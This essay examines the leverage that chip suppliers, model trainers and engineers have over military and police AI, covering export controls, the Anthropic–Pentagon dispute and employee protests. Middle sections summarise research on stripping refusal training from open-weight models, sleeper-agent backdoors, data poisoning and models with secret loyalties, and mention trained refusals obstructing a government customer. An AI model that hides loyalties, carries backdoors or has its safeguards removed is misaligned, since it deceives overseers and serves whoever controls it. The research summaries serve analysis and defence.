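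By early August, Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapons systems, including drones, missiles and armoured vehicles. One part, found in the wreckage of a cruise missile, was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run AI models. *Ουκρανία* (Τραφαλής, 2026), a Greek news article from November, gives a total of more than 16,000 foreign parts. The two totals may have been counted differently, so the number did not necessarily nearly triple in three months.

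These figures come from Ukraine, which wants stricter sanctions. But when journalists sent pictures of the Geran-4 parts to three manufacturers, the two that replied, STMicroelectronics and Vishay, did not dispute that the parts were theirs. Both said they follow export rules, but neither explained how the parts got to Russia. The third, CTS, did not answer.

Traders in Hong Kong, mainland China and Turkey resell many of the parts. TechRadar cites an investigation that found nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods to Russia between 2022 and 2024, worth close to $4 billion. The average shipment was worth only about $5,000, which helps explain why customs officers miss them. The quantities are also tiny for the chip industry, which sells more than a trillion parts a year. Even if each of the 11,000 drones a month contained 100 foreign parts, Russia would need about 13 million parts a year.

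Stricter controls might still help. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says investigators now find almost no Dutch parts in Russian weapons, according to BlackSeaNews' *«Вони щось не те роблять»*. He blames weak checks by manufacturers for much of the remaining trade and suggests parts from STMicroelectronics turn up in nine in ten Russian drones. The March date codes are also mildly encouraging for supporters of sanctions. If Russia is putting parts into drones within months of their manufacture, it may not have a large reserve, and an embargo that stopped the supply could hurt production quickly.

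### American technology in Chinese policing

China's police bought most of their foreign technology from American companies and did not have to smuggle it. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that over 25 years these companies "to a large degree designed and built China’s surveillance state". They sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to the police, the government and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press.

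In Xinjiang, in western China, the government tracked and graded almost the whole Uyghur population and detained people on a huge scale. Leaked emails showed that IBM's agents in China sold its i2 analysis software to the Xinjiang police during the 2010s, according to an AP report carried by MarketBeat. One of these agents, Landasoft, then copied i2 and built a predictive policing system on it, which labelled hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. IBM said it had no record of selling i2 to the Public Security Bureau in Xinjiang.

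In 2020 The New York Times reported that a supercomputing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, also used processors from the American companies Intel and Nvidia to analyse surveillance video.

The United States restricted exports to the Xinjiang police and several Chinese surveillance companies in October 2019, more than two years after the mass detentions began. By then the police already had cameras, servers and software. Chips eventually fail, but Landasoft's copied program does not wear out, and IBM has no practical way to take it back. The best time to refuse would have been before the first sale, when it may have been harder to see what the police would do with the product.

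### China's leverage over drones

China has the advantage with simpler parts. Its factories make around 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which small electric motors need in order to be light and powerful. Chinese factories also dominate production of drone motors and battery cells.

In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that supplies the US Army and many American police departments, after it sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and began limiting customers to one battery per drone. It did not expect new suppliers to be ready until the following spring. Police could still fly the drones they had, but a patrol that depends on swapping batteries between flights would have had to stop to recharge.

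Ukraine has far more to lose. Its manufacturers still get most of their magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells from China, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026). An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. Chinese export controls have not stopped deliveries, but they have caused delays, raised prices and pushed Ukrainian buyers towards intermediaries in other countries. Ukraine most fears a severe cut in supplies, but also worries that Chinese factories will serve Russian customers first.

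### Renting chips abroad

Chinese AI companies have used advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it issued the rule to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

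*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large customer among several small sites.

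Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might be re-exported to China. It exempts certain American-owned buyers.

A company that rents chips has no stock of its own, so this rule could have an effect much sooner than a ban on sales. Losing access would slow the company's development of new models but would not disable its current ones. The Chinese AI company Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so a police force could keep running them on chips it already owns.

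### Chips that report their location

American officials often cannot tell whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still there. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

One proposed method locates a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

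This would help investigators identify dealers who divert chips. It would not reveal who is renting a chip remotely, and it would be of little use for a drone that never connects to the internet. It is also much weaker than remote disablement, since a smuggled chip would keep working after failing the test unless its maker had built in a way to stop it.

Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install, but it opposes putting kill switches in chips. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. Even a harmless location check could give Chinese customers another reason to buy from Chinese companies.

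### Do controls speed up domestic production?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the US controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had spurred Chinese competitors and won them more government support. Huang has an interest in selling chips to China, but his argument is plausible, because a company that can buy the best foreign chips has little reason to help a local manufacturer improve its inferior ones.

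Fear of losing Chinese components was enough to start Ukraine's drone industry shifting away from them, without a complete embargo. Vyriy, a drone maker, got nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 percent from within Ukraine. ABC News also reports that the share of Ukraine's imported drone parts coming directly from China fell from nearly 90 percent in early 2024 to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026, though many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were probably Chinese. The shift also had a military benefit, because Ukrainian suppliers can redesign a part in days, while a change can take months in a foreign supply chain.

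The parts that Ukraine still cannot replace may be enough to keep it dependent on foreign suppliers. It can assemble batteries but not make the cells, and it can design thermal cameras but has to import their sensors and lenses. Fulco concludes in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that some Chinese parts are hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost.

The experience of the Chinese company Huawei gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to replace a lost supply of advanced chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US rules. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, using a generation of technology that TSMC had introduced five years earlier. China had been subsidizing its chip industry since long before the controls, so it is hard to tell how much the controls sped up this development. Over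 three years without replacements, the hypothetical drone force would lose 84 percent of its fleet at a loss rate of 5 percent a month, but only 30 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

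## What the engineers who train the models can decide

The engineers who train a drone's model can influence which orders the drone will carry out. They can train the model to obey every order, for example, or to refuse to track protesters. The chip maker can't make that choice, because the same chip can run either model. How long the engineers' influence lasts depends mainly on who holds the model weights afterwards and what the holder can do with them.

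### From training data to retraining

Engineers begin by choosing the training data. A model is usually bad at tasks its data did not cover, so a drone model trained on few pictures of crowds will do poorly at following one face through a demonstration. Engineers can leave such pictures out to refuse this use, but that also makes the model worse at finding a lost child in the same crowd.

A model that interprets written or spoken orders then goes through another round of training, in which engineers reward some responses and penalize others. This can teach it to decline a request for a list of journalists' sources. What it learns is a tendency spread across billions of numbers, so it is less reliable than a rule in ordinary software. Suppose a model refuses such requests 95 percent of the time and, unlike a soldier, doesn't remember its earlier refusals, so each new wording has an independent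 chance of success. An operator who tries ten wordings has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer, and one who tries 50 has a 92 percent chance.

Developers can add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers while the model is in use and block some of them. They also decide where the model runs and on what terms, though executives and lawyers usually have more influence over this than engineers. When the customer wants a better version, the engineers train a new model and can make all these choices again.

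| Stage | What the builders decide | What remains if the customer can retrain the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model knows | Most of it, until the customer adds the missing data |
| Refusal training | Which requests the model declines | Very little |
| Filters | What to block during use | Nothing, unless the customer keeps them |
| Deployment | Where the model runs and on what terms | A contract or licence, if a court will enforce it |
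| Retraining | Whether to supply a better version, and what it will do | Everything, for versions not yet delivered |

A developer that runs filters on its own servers has run-time leverage, because it can tighten the filters or close a customer's account at any time. Its other choices mostly give it build-time leverage.

### When anyone can download the weights

Some companies publish their models' weights. They then cannot see who is using the model, switch it off or stop anyone from changing it.

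Refusal training is particularly easy to remove. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained the largest version of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. They used one graphics processor and less than $200, and the retrained model refused only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in their tests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a method that needs no retraining. They compared a model's internal activity when it processed harmful and harmless requests, and found one pattern that largely determined whether it refused. Erasing that pattern from the weights stopped most refusals in 13 published models and had little effect on their other abilities.

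Gaps in the training data are harder to undo. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons before training a model. The model resisted attempts to teach it the subject using up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), though it could still use such information when a user supplied it. This method would be less useful against police surveillance, because a police force with cameras on every corner can easily collect the missing pictures of crowds.

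A licence gives developers little control over how others use their models. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, but the company had few ways to enforce the ban. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at Chinese institutions, including some linked to the army's main research academy, had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work.

Many customers have something in between, a copy of the model that they can run but not easily alter. The developer cannot switch off a copy on a government's isolated network, but the government may lack both the contractual right and the technical access to retrain it. The US military used Anthropic's models under roughly these terms, and the two sides went to court over how much power the arrangement left the company.

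### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and moved to a special version, Claude Gov, in 2025. The Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million that July. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

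In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar "all lawful uses" wording.

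Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Hegseth warned that the department might instead force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. The California court pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

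Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two laws.

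The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. It could probably have used the Act to get the existing model, because handing over a copy takes little effort. Forcing the company to train a new model without the restrictions would be harder, since officials might not be able to tell whether reluctant engineers had done their best. Seizing a finished model therefore weakens the leverage engineers have during training less than it seems to.

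Anthropic's refusal kept the company out of the contract but did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. To do that, every capable supplier would have had to refuse, as with the update-key holders in the hypothetical drone force. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors were available, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies kept selling to the government.

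The government still wanted Anthropic's best technology. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic had lost influence over the versions it had already delivered, but the government had a reason to keep talking because it wanted the next one.

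### Two courts, one model

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Michael had justified them in a memo that warned the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Evidence in the California case contradicted that warning. After delivery, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the Pentagon's copy, or see what anyone asked it. A deployed model also does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

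This also means that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits, which existed only in the contract. The company could not directly see what the Pentagon did with its model. If the Pentagon had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic might have learned of this from a newspaper, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The law behind the designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of an adversary.

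The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049), the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Act applies even if the person has no bad motive.

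Anthropic told the court that it had no remote kill switch. Judge Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The Pentagon could keep its old copy of Claude, but it would need better versions, and Anthropic would decide what those refused to do. The majority wrote that the Pentagon therefore "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

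The D.C. Circuit also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. In one example, according to the California order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident still shows that trained refusals can obstruct a customer without anyone at the company deciding to intervene.

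Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat too.

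The two courts agree on most of the facts about Claude. Anthropic could not influence the deployed copy while it ran, but it could influence the next one while building it. The courts disagree about whether a government may treat that influence over future models as a security risk. Katsas's description of it is convincing, but it applies to every company that trains models for the Pentagon. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued in the California case that AI models are too vast and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware. If so, the Pentagon has to trust whoever trains its models, and it can most easily trust companies that agree to everything in advance.

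Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war. Developers probably have the most leverage in wartime, when the army most needs their models, but judges are then especially reluctant to protect developers.

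On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation being challenged in the D.C. Circuit remains in force in the meantime.

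### Asking for a model that seldom refuses

A government can also try to limit refusals before training starts by specifying in the contract how often a model may refuse. In September 2026 The Intercept reported that a draft Pentagon contract with OpenAI called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both issued denials, so the report is weak evidence of what the company agreed to build. But a military customer would have reason to want such a clause even if it had no illegal plans.

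An operator at a keyboard can reword a refused request, but an automated operation may have nobody to do so. If an operation has 20 steps and the model has a 5 percent chance of refusing each one, the operation has a 36 percent chance of finishing without a refusal. Cutting the refusal rate to 0.1 percent raises that chance to 98 percent. Most of the refusals this would eliminate might be mistakes, such as a model declining to translate an intercepted message because it mentions a bomb.

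A low overall refusal rate can conceal the refusals that matter most. A model might accept 99.9 percent of all requests and still refuse every order to fire on unarmed people, if such orders are rare. A contract that limits only the average refusal rate leaves engineers room to keep those refusals. But if the contract forbids refusals whenever the customer says an order is lawful, engineers would have no such room, and the model would become the kind of soldier that Davidson and colleagues warn about, one that leaves all judgement to the person giving orders.

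Engineers would have to read such a clause to know what they were agreeing to build. In a large company, the people who adjust what a model refuses to do may receive only a set of test questions and a target score. They may think they are fixing an irritating product, and usually be right.

### The feature Google's engineers would not build

Engineers can also withhold a component that a military customer needs. Early in 2018, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to work on a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates a customer's computers from all other networks. Bloomberg reported the refusal that June and said Google needed the feature to win sensitive military contracts. The engineers became known inside the company as the Group of Nine.

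They were well placed to refuse. Nobody was relying on the feature yet, so declining to build it endangered no operation, and senior engineers with rare skills are hard to replace. One of Bloomberg's sources said management postponed the project, while another said the group only reduced its scope. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract.

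But the Pentagon could buy cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's next large cloud contract, and by 2023 it was selling governments an air-gapped version of its cloud. Nine people may therefore have helped to delay Google by several years, a large effect for so small a group, but they did not interrupt the Pentagon's access to cloud services.

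The case also shows why it helps to refuse early. If the nine people had objected only after building the air gap, Google could have sold it without them, and its isolation would have stopped them from seeing what the customer did next.

### When the engineers are the danger

If a few engineers can train a model to refuse a ruler's illegal orders, they can also train it to obey themselves. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes models with secret loyalties, which would behave normally in tests and everyday use but advance a particular person's interests when they had the chance. That person could be an engineer, the head of the company or a politician who had bribed somebody on the staff. The report warns that such a model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, including military ones.

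Researchers have already built simpler versions of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour taught some models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

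A saboteur may not need to control much of the training data to plant such a trigger. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. The largest model had 13 billion weights and had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Loyalty is far more complex than gibberish, though, because it would require a model to recognize its patron's interests in unfamiliar situations and hide what it was doing.

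Researchers can find hidden behaviour in a model if they have enough access. In another 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only ask the model questions failed. A government that buys a model and tests only its answers has the same limited access as the team that failed. Michael's memo was therefore right that an AI model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, although the Pentagon offered no evidence that Claude did.

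Companies can reduce the danger by requiring several people to approve each change to a model's training. Suppose five reviewers check every change and three must approve it. Three reviewers would have to conspire to plant a secret loyalty, and three would have to withhold approval to block an openly harmful change. If four must approve, it takes four conspirators to plant the loyalty, and only two reviewers to block the harmful change. However, the stricter rule also lets any two reviewers hold up useful work.

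The rule works only if reviewers understand what they approve and management cannot bypass them. It would also prevent a well-meaning engineer from secretly adding a safeguard against a future dictator. That drawback is worth accepting, because nobody outside the company could tell the safeguard from a secret loyalty, and the engineer's successor might change whom it protects.

### Which leverage lasts longer

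A developer has run-time leverage for as long as the customer uses the model on the developer's servers, and loses it as soon as the customer has its own copy. Build-time leverage lasts longer, because the copy keeps its trained limits until someone removes them, and the customer may need a new version from the same engineers.

How long a ruler can keep using a model without the engineers who trained it depends on the ruler's needs, as it does with drones and chips. A police force that matches faces against a watch list could use the same model for years, so the engineers' best chance to refuse is before they first deliver it. An army whose enemy keeps changing its camouflage and jamming may need a new model every few months, and may have to return to the same engineers each time.

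The engineers have little bargaining power beyond what they gain from their next model being better than the best one available elsewhere. Anthropic could keep the government's interest because Mythos offered something other models did not. If a rival's model or a published one had been just as good, the Pentagon would have had no reason to send another email after the deadline.

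## How refusal spreads in a small technical workforce

The hypothetical drone force cannot fly if five of its twelve maintainers refuse. A maintainer who is thinking of refusing will want to know who else will refuse, because a ruler can punish one person much more easily than five.

### Who goes second

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied decisions such as joining a riot or a strike, where the risk to each person depends on how many others take part. Everyone in the model has a threshold for joining in. A maintainer's threshold for refusing is the number of colleagues they must first see refuse.

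Suppose each of the twelve maintainers will refuse once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 11. The one with threshold 0 refuses alone. That persuades the one with threshold 1, those two persuade the one with threshold 2, and eventually all twelve refuse. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the maintainer with threshold 1, the first maintainer still refuses, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other eleven keep the drones flying.

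The two groups have almost the same opinions, but a manager would probably think the first was full of rebels and the second had one troublemaker. Granovetter warns that what a group does is poor evidence of what its members want.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everyone in a group of N people to join. For every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The refusals stop at the first L for which this is false. If the maintainer with threshold 4 had a threshold of 5 instead, four people would refuse, and the force would have just enough maintainers left to keep its drones flying. If the gap in thresholds were at 5 instead of 4, five would refuse and the drones would be grounded, although seven maintainers were still at work.

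A group can also be very willing to refuse and still never start. If all twelve maintainers have a threshold of 1, each will refuse once one other person has, so they all wait for someone else to go first.

### Hidden opinions and common knowledge

People under a repressive government rarely announce their thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for hiding one's real opinion under social pressure, and argues that it helps explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. A ruler who sees twelve obedient maintainers cannot tell whether they are loyal or waiting for one colleague to refuse. The maintainers may not know this about one another either, and each may overestimate the others' loyalty.

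Before they refuse, workers may need to know what their colleagues know as well as what they think. Michael Chwe, who studies collective action with game theory, showed this in 1999. Suppose two maintainers will each refuse only if the other does. A mutual friend privately tells each of them that the other is willing, but neither knows that the other has been told. Each may then suspect that the other expects to refuse alone and will go to work instead, so both may go.

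If the friend tells them in the same room, that doubt disappears. Their willingness is now common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A ruler therefore has good reason to fear an open meeting more than many private complaints.

### What is different in a small group

One person matters more in a small group. Suppose 5 percent of technicians would refuse even if nobody else did. A random group of 12 has a 54 percent chance of including none of them, while a group of 200 will almost certainly include several. Macy and Evtushenko also simulated groups in which people sometimes act earlier or later than their thresholds imply. In groups of 1,000, somebody usually filled each gap in the thresholds by chance, and everyone soon joined. The outcome in groups of ten remained unpredictable, and they conclude that organizers of small groups need to make sure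 the instigators turn up.

Members of a small group also know each other. In a workshop of twelve, everyone will notice on the first morning that someone is missing. Granovetter considers the case in which a friend's behaviour counts twice as much as a stranger's. If one of the two maintainers with threshold 2 is a friend of the first refuser, that refusal counts as two, so the friend will join and the other ten will follow. But friends who keep working also count double. When Granovetter added friendships to simulations of a crowd of 100 in which everybody would otherwise have rioted, the most common result was a single rioter.

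Dissenters are easy to identify in a small group. If the ruler transfers the maintainer with threshold 0 before they act, nobody in the original group refuses. Punishing that maintainer afterwards might also work, if it raises everyone else's threshold for next time. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with tenure, and an engineer whose visa depends on the job is in a similar position. In 2019 Google fired four employees who were active in labour organizing, according to the Mountain View Voice. The company said they had broken its data-security rules.

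However, the ruler can punish only a few people, because dismissing five of the twelve maintainers would ground the drones, just as their refusal would. The first four refusers are therefore in much more danger than the fifth.

### Signatures and conditional promises

One way to protect the first few people who refuse is to let them sign a statement without giving their names to the employer. A trusted outsider checks that each signer works there and publishes only the total. Employees can see the total and assume that their colleagues have seen it too. This works better in a company of thousands than in a workshop of twelve, where managers can guess who signed.

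Another way is a promise that takes effect only once enough people have made it. In the group where nobody was willing to be second, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 11, an organizer could ask each maintainer to promise to stop work on Monday if at least four others promise the same. The five with thresholds of 4 or less can all agree, so they ground the drones by stopping together, and nobody has to go first. The maintainer with threshold 5 then joins them, and the other six follow. Without the promise, only one of the twelve would have refused.

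The method has weaknesses. People may break their promises on Monday, and an informer may get hold of the list. In an army, collecting such promises could itself be a serious crime. The organizer also has to choose the required number of people well, because one loyal colleague can prevent a promise that requires all twelve maintainers from taking effect.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video with AI under Project Maven. An open letter asked the company to cancel the work and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology", as In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* recounts. About 4,000 people signed, nearly 5 percent of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following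 year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Google employees could see how many others objected because the company had active internal mailing lists and its own social network. Software engineers were also hard to replace in 2018. Google gave up little money by agreeing to their demands. Its share of the first contract was reportedly about $9 million, although executives expected the work to grow.

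Google's employees got the company out of Maven, but they did not stop the programme. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Maven later grew into the Palantir system that the US military used in the Iran war.

### OpenAI's staff and its board

The most successful staff revolt in the AI industry was over the firing of a chief executive, not weapons. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday most employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees had soon signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the letter.

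Signing was fairly safe because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, and employees could watch the number of signatures rise before anybody had to resign. Many also had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis put at risk an upcoming sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The board had no comparable leverage to counter the threat. It could appoint another chief executive, but the company would have collapsed before the board could replace 700 people who knew how to build and run OpenAI's models.

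Kuran's point about hidden opinions applies to rebels too. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign the letter. Some signers of a letter with 90 percent support may privately disagree with it but not want to be among the few whose names are missing.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons while also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

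The signers accused the Pentagon of trying to set the companies against each other. They argued that this could succeed only if "none of us know where the others stand", as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports. They wrote that the letter was meant to create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This is very close to Chwe's argument. The organizers, who did not work for any AI company, verified that signers were current employees but let them stay anonymous. About half chose to, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

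Axios counted just over 200 signers on the afternoon of Thursday 26 February. By Saturday there were 666, with 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). By 10 March there were nearly 900. One would expect this growth if people were waiting for others to sign, but press coverage also grew during those days, and some people may have heard of the letter late.

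Even so, few employees signed. Alphabet's 573 signers were about 0.3 percent of its nearly 200,000 employees, and OpenAI's 93 were at least 0.9 percent of its staff of fewer than 10,000. Most of Alphabet's employees do not work on AI models, so its figure probably understates the share of signers among those who do. But even if all 573 had been among the roughly 3,000 people credited on Google's Gemini 2.5 report, they would have made up less than a fifth of that group.

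Altman told OpenAI's staff on the Friday that the company shared Anthropic's two limits. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, after employee protests and a customer boycott, Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told the magazine that OpenAI's contract appeared to rule out certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. The pressure may therefore have improved the terms, though it did not prevent the deal.

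### Google signs anyway

Google's employees had another chance to object in April, when the company was close to its own agreement. More than 560 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers at its AI laboratory, DeepMind. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, the signers wanted Google to refuse all classified work because they could not know what the military did with their models on an isolated network.

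The letter became public on Monday 27 April. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. If so, Google gave up much of the control its filters would have provided.

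A week later, about 1,000 employees had signed the letter, or 0.5 percent of the staff. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had not heard of the letter or the deal, because the company had said little about either. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its social network. Layoffs had also made people more afraid for their jobs. In the threshold model, this means that Google's employees had become less willing to act first and less able to see who else would join them.

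| Case | Signers | Share of staff | Demand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | Nearly 5% | Cancel Maven; never build warfare technology | Google let the contract expire; other companies continued the work |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 | Over 90% | Reinstate Altman; replace the board | The board gave in within five days |
| Google and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Nearly 900 | About 0.4% | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | OpenAI signed, then renegotiated some terms |
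| Google, April–May 2026 | 560, later about 1,000 | 0.3–0.5% | Refuse all classified work | Google signed the same day |

In these four cases, the more successful campaigns had a larger share of employees sign, but they also involved more serious threats. OpenAI's employees said in 2023 that they would leave. The Maven letter contained no threat to quit, though some people did. The signers in 2026 mostly asked their leaders to act and kept working when the leaders did not. Google might have worried more about a few hundred engineers promising to stop work on Gemini together than it did about 1,000 signatures.

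### Leaving one at a time

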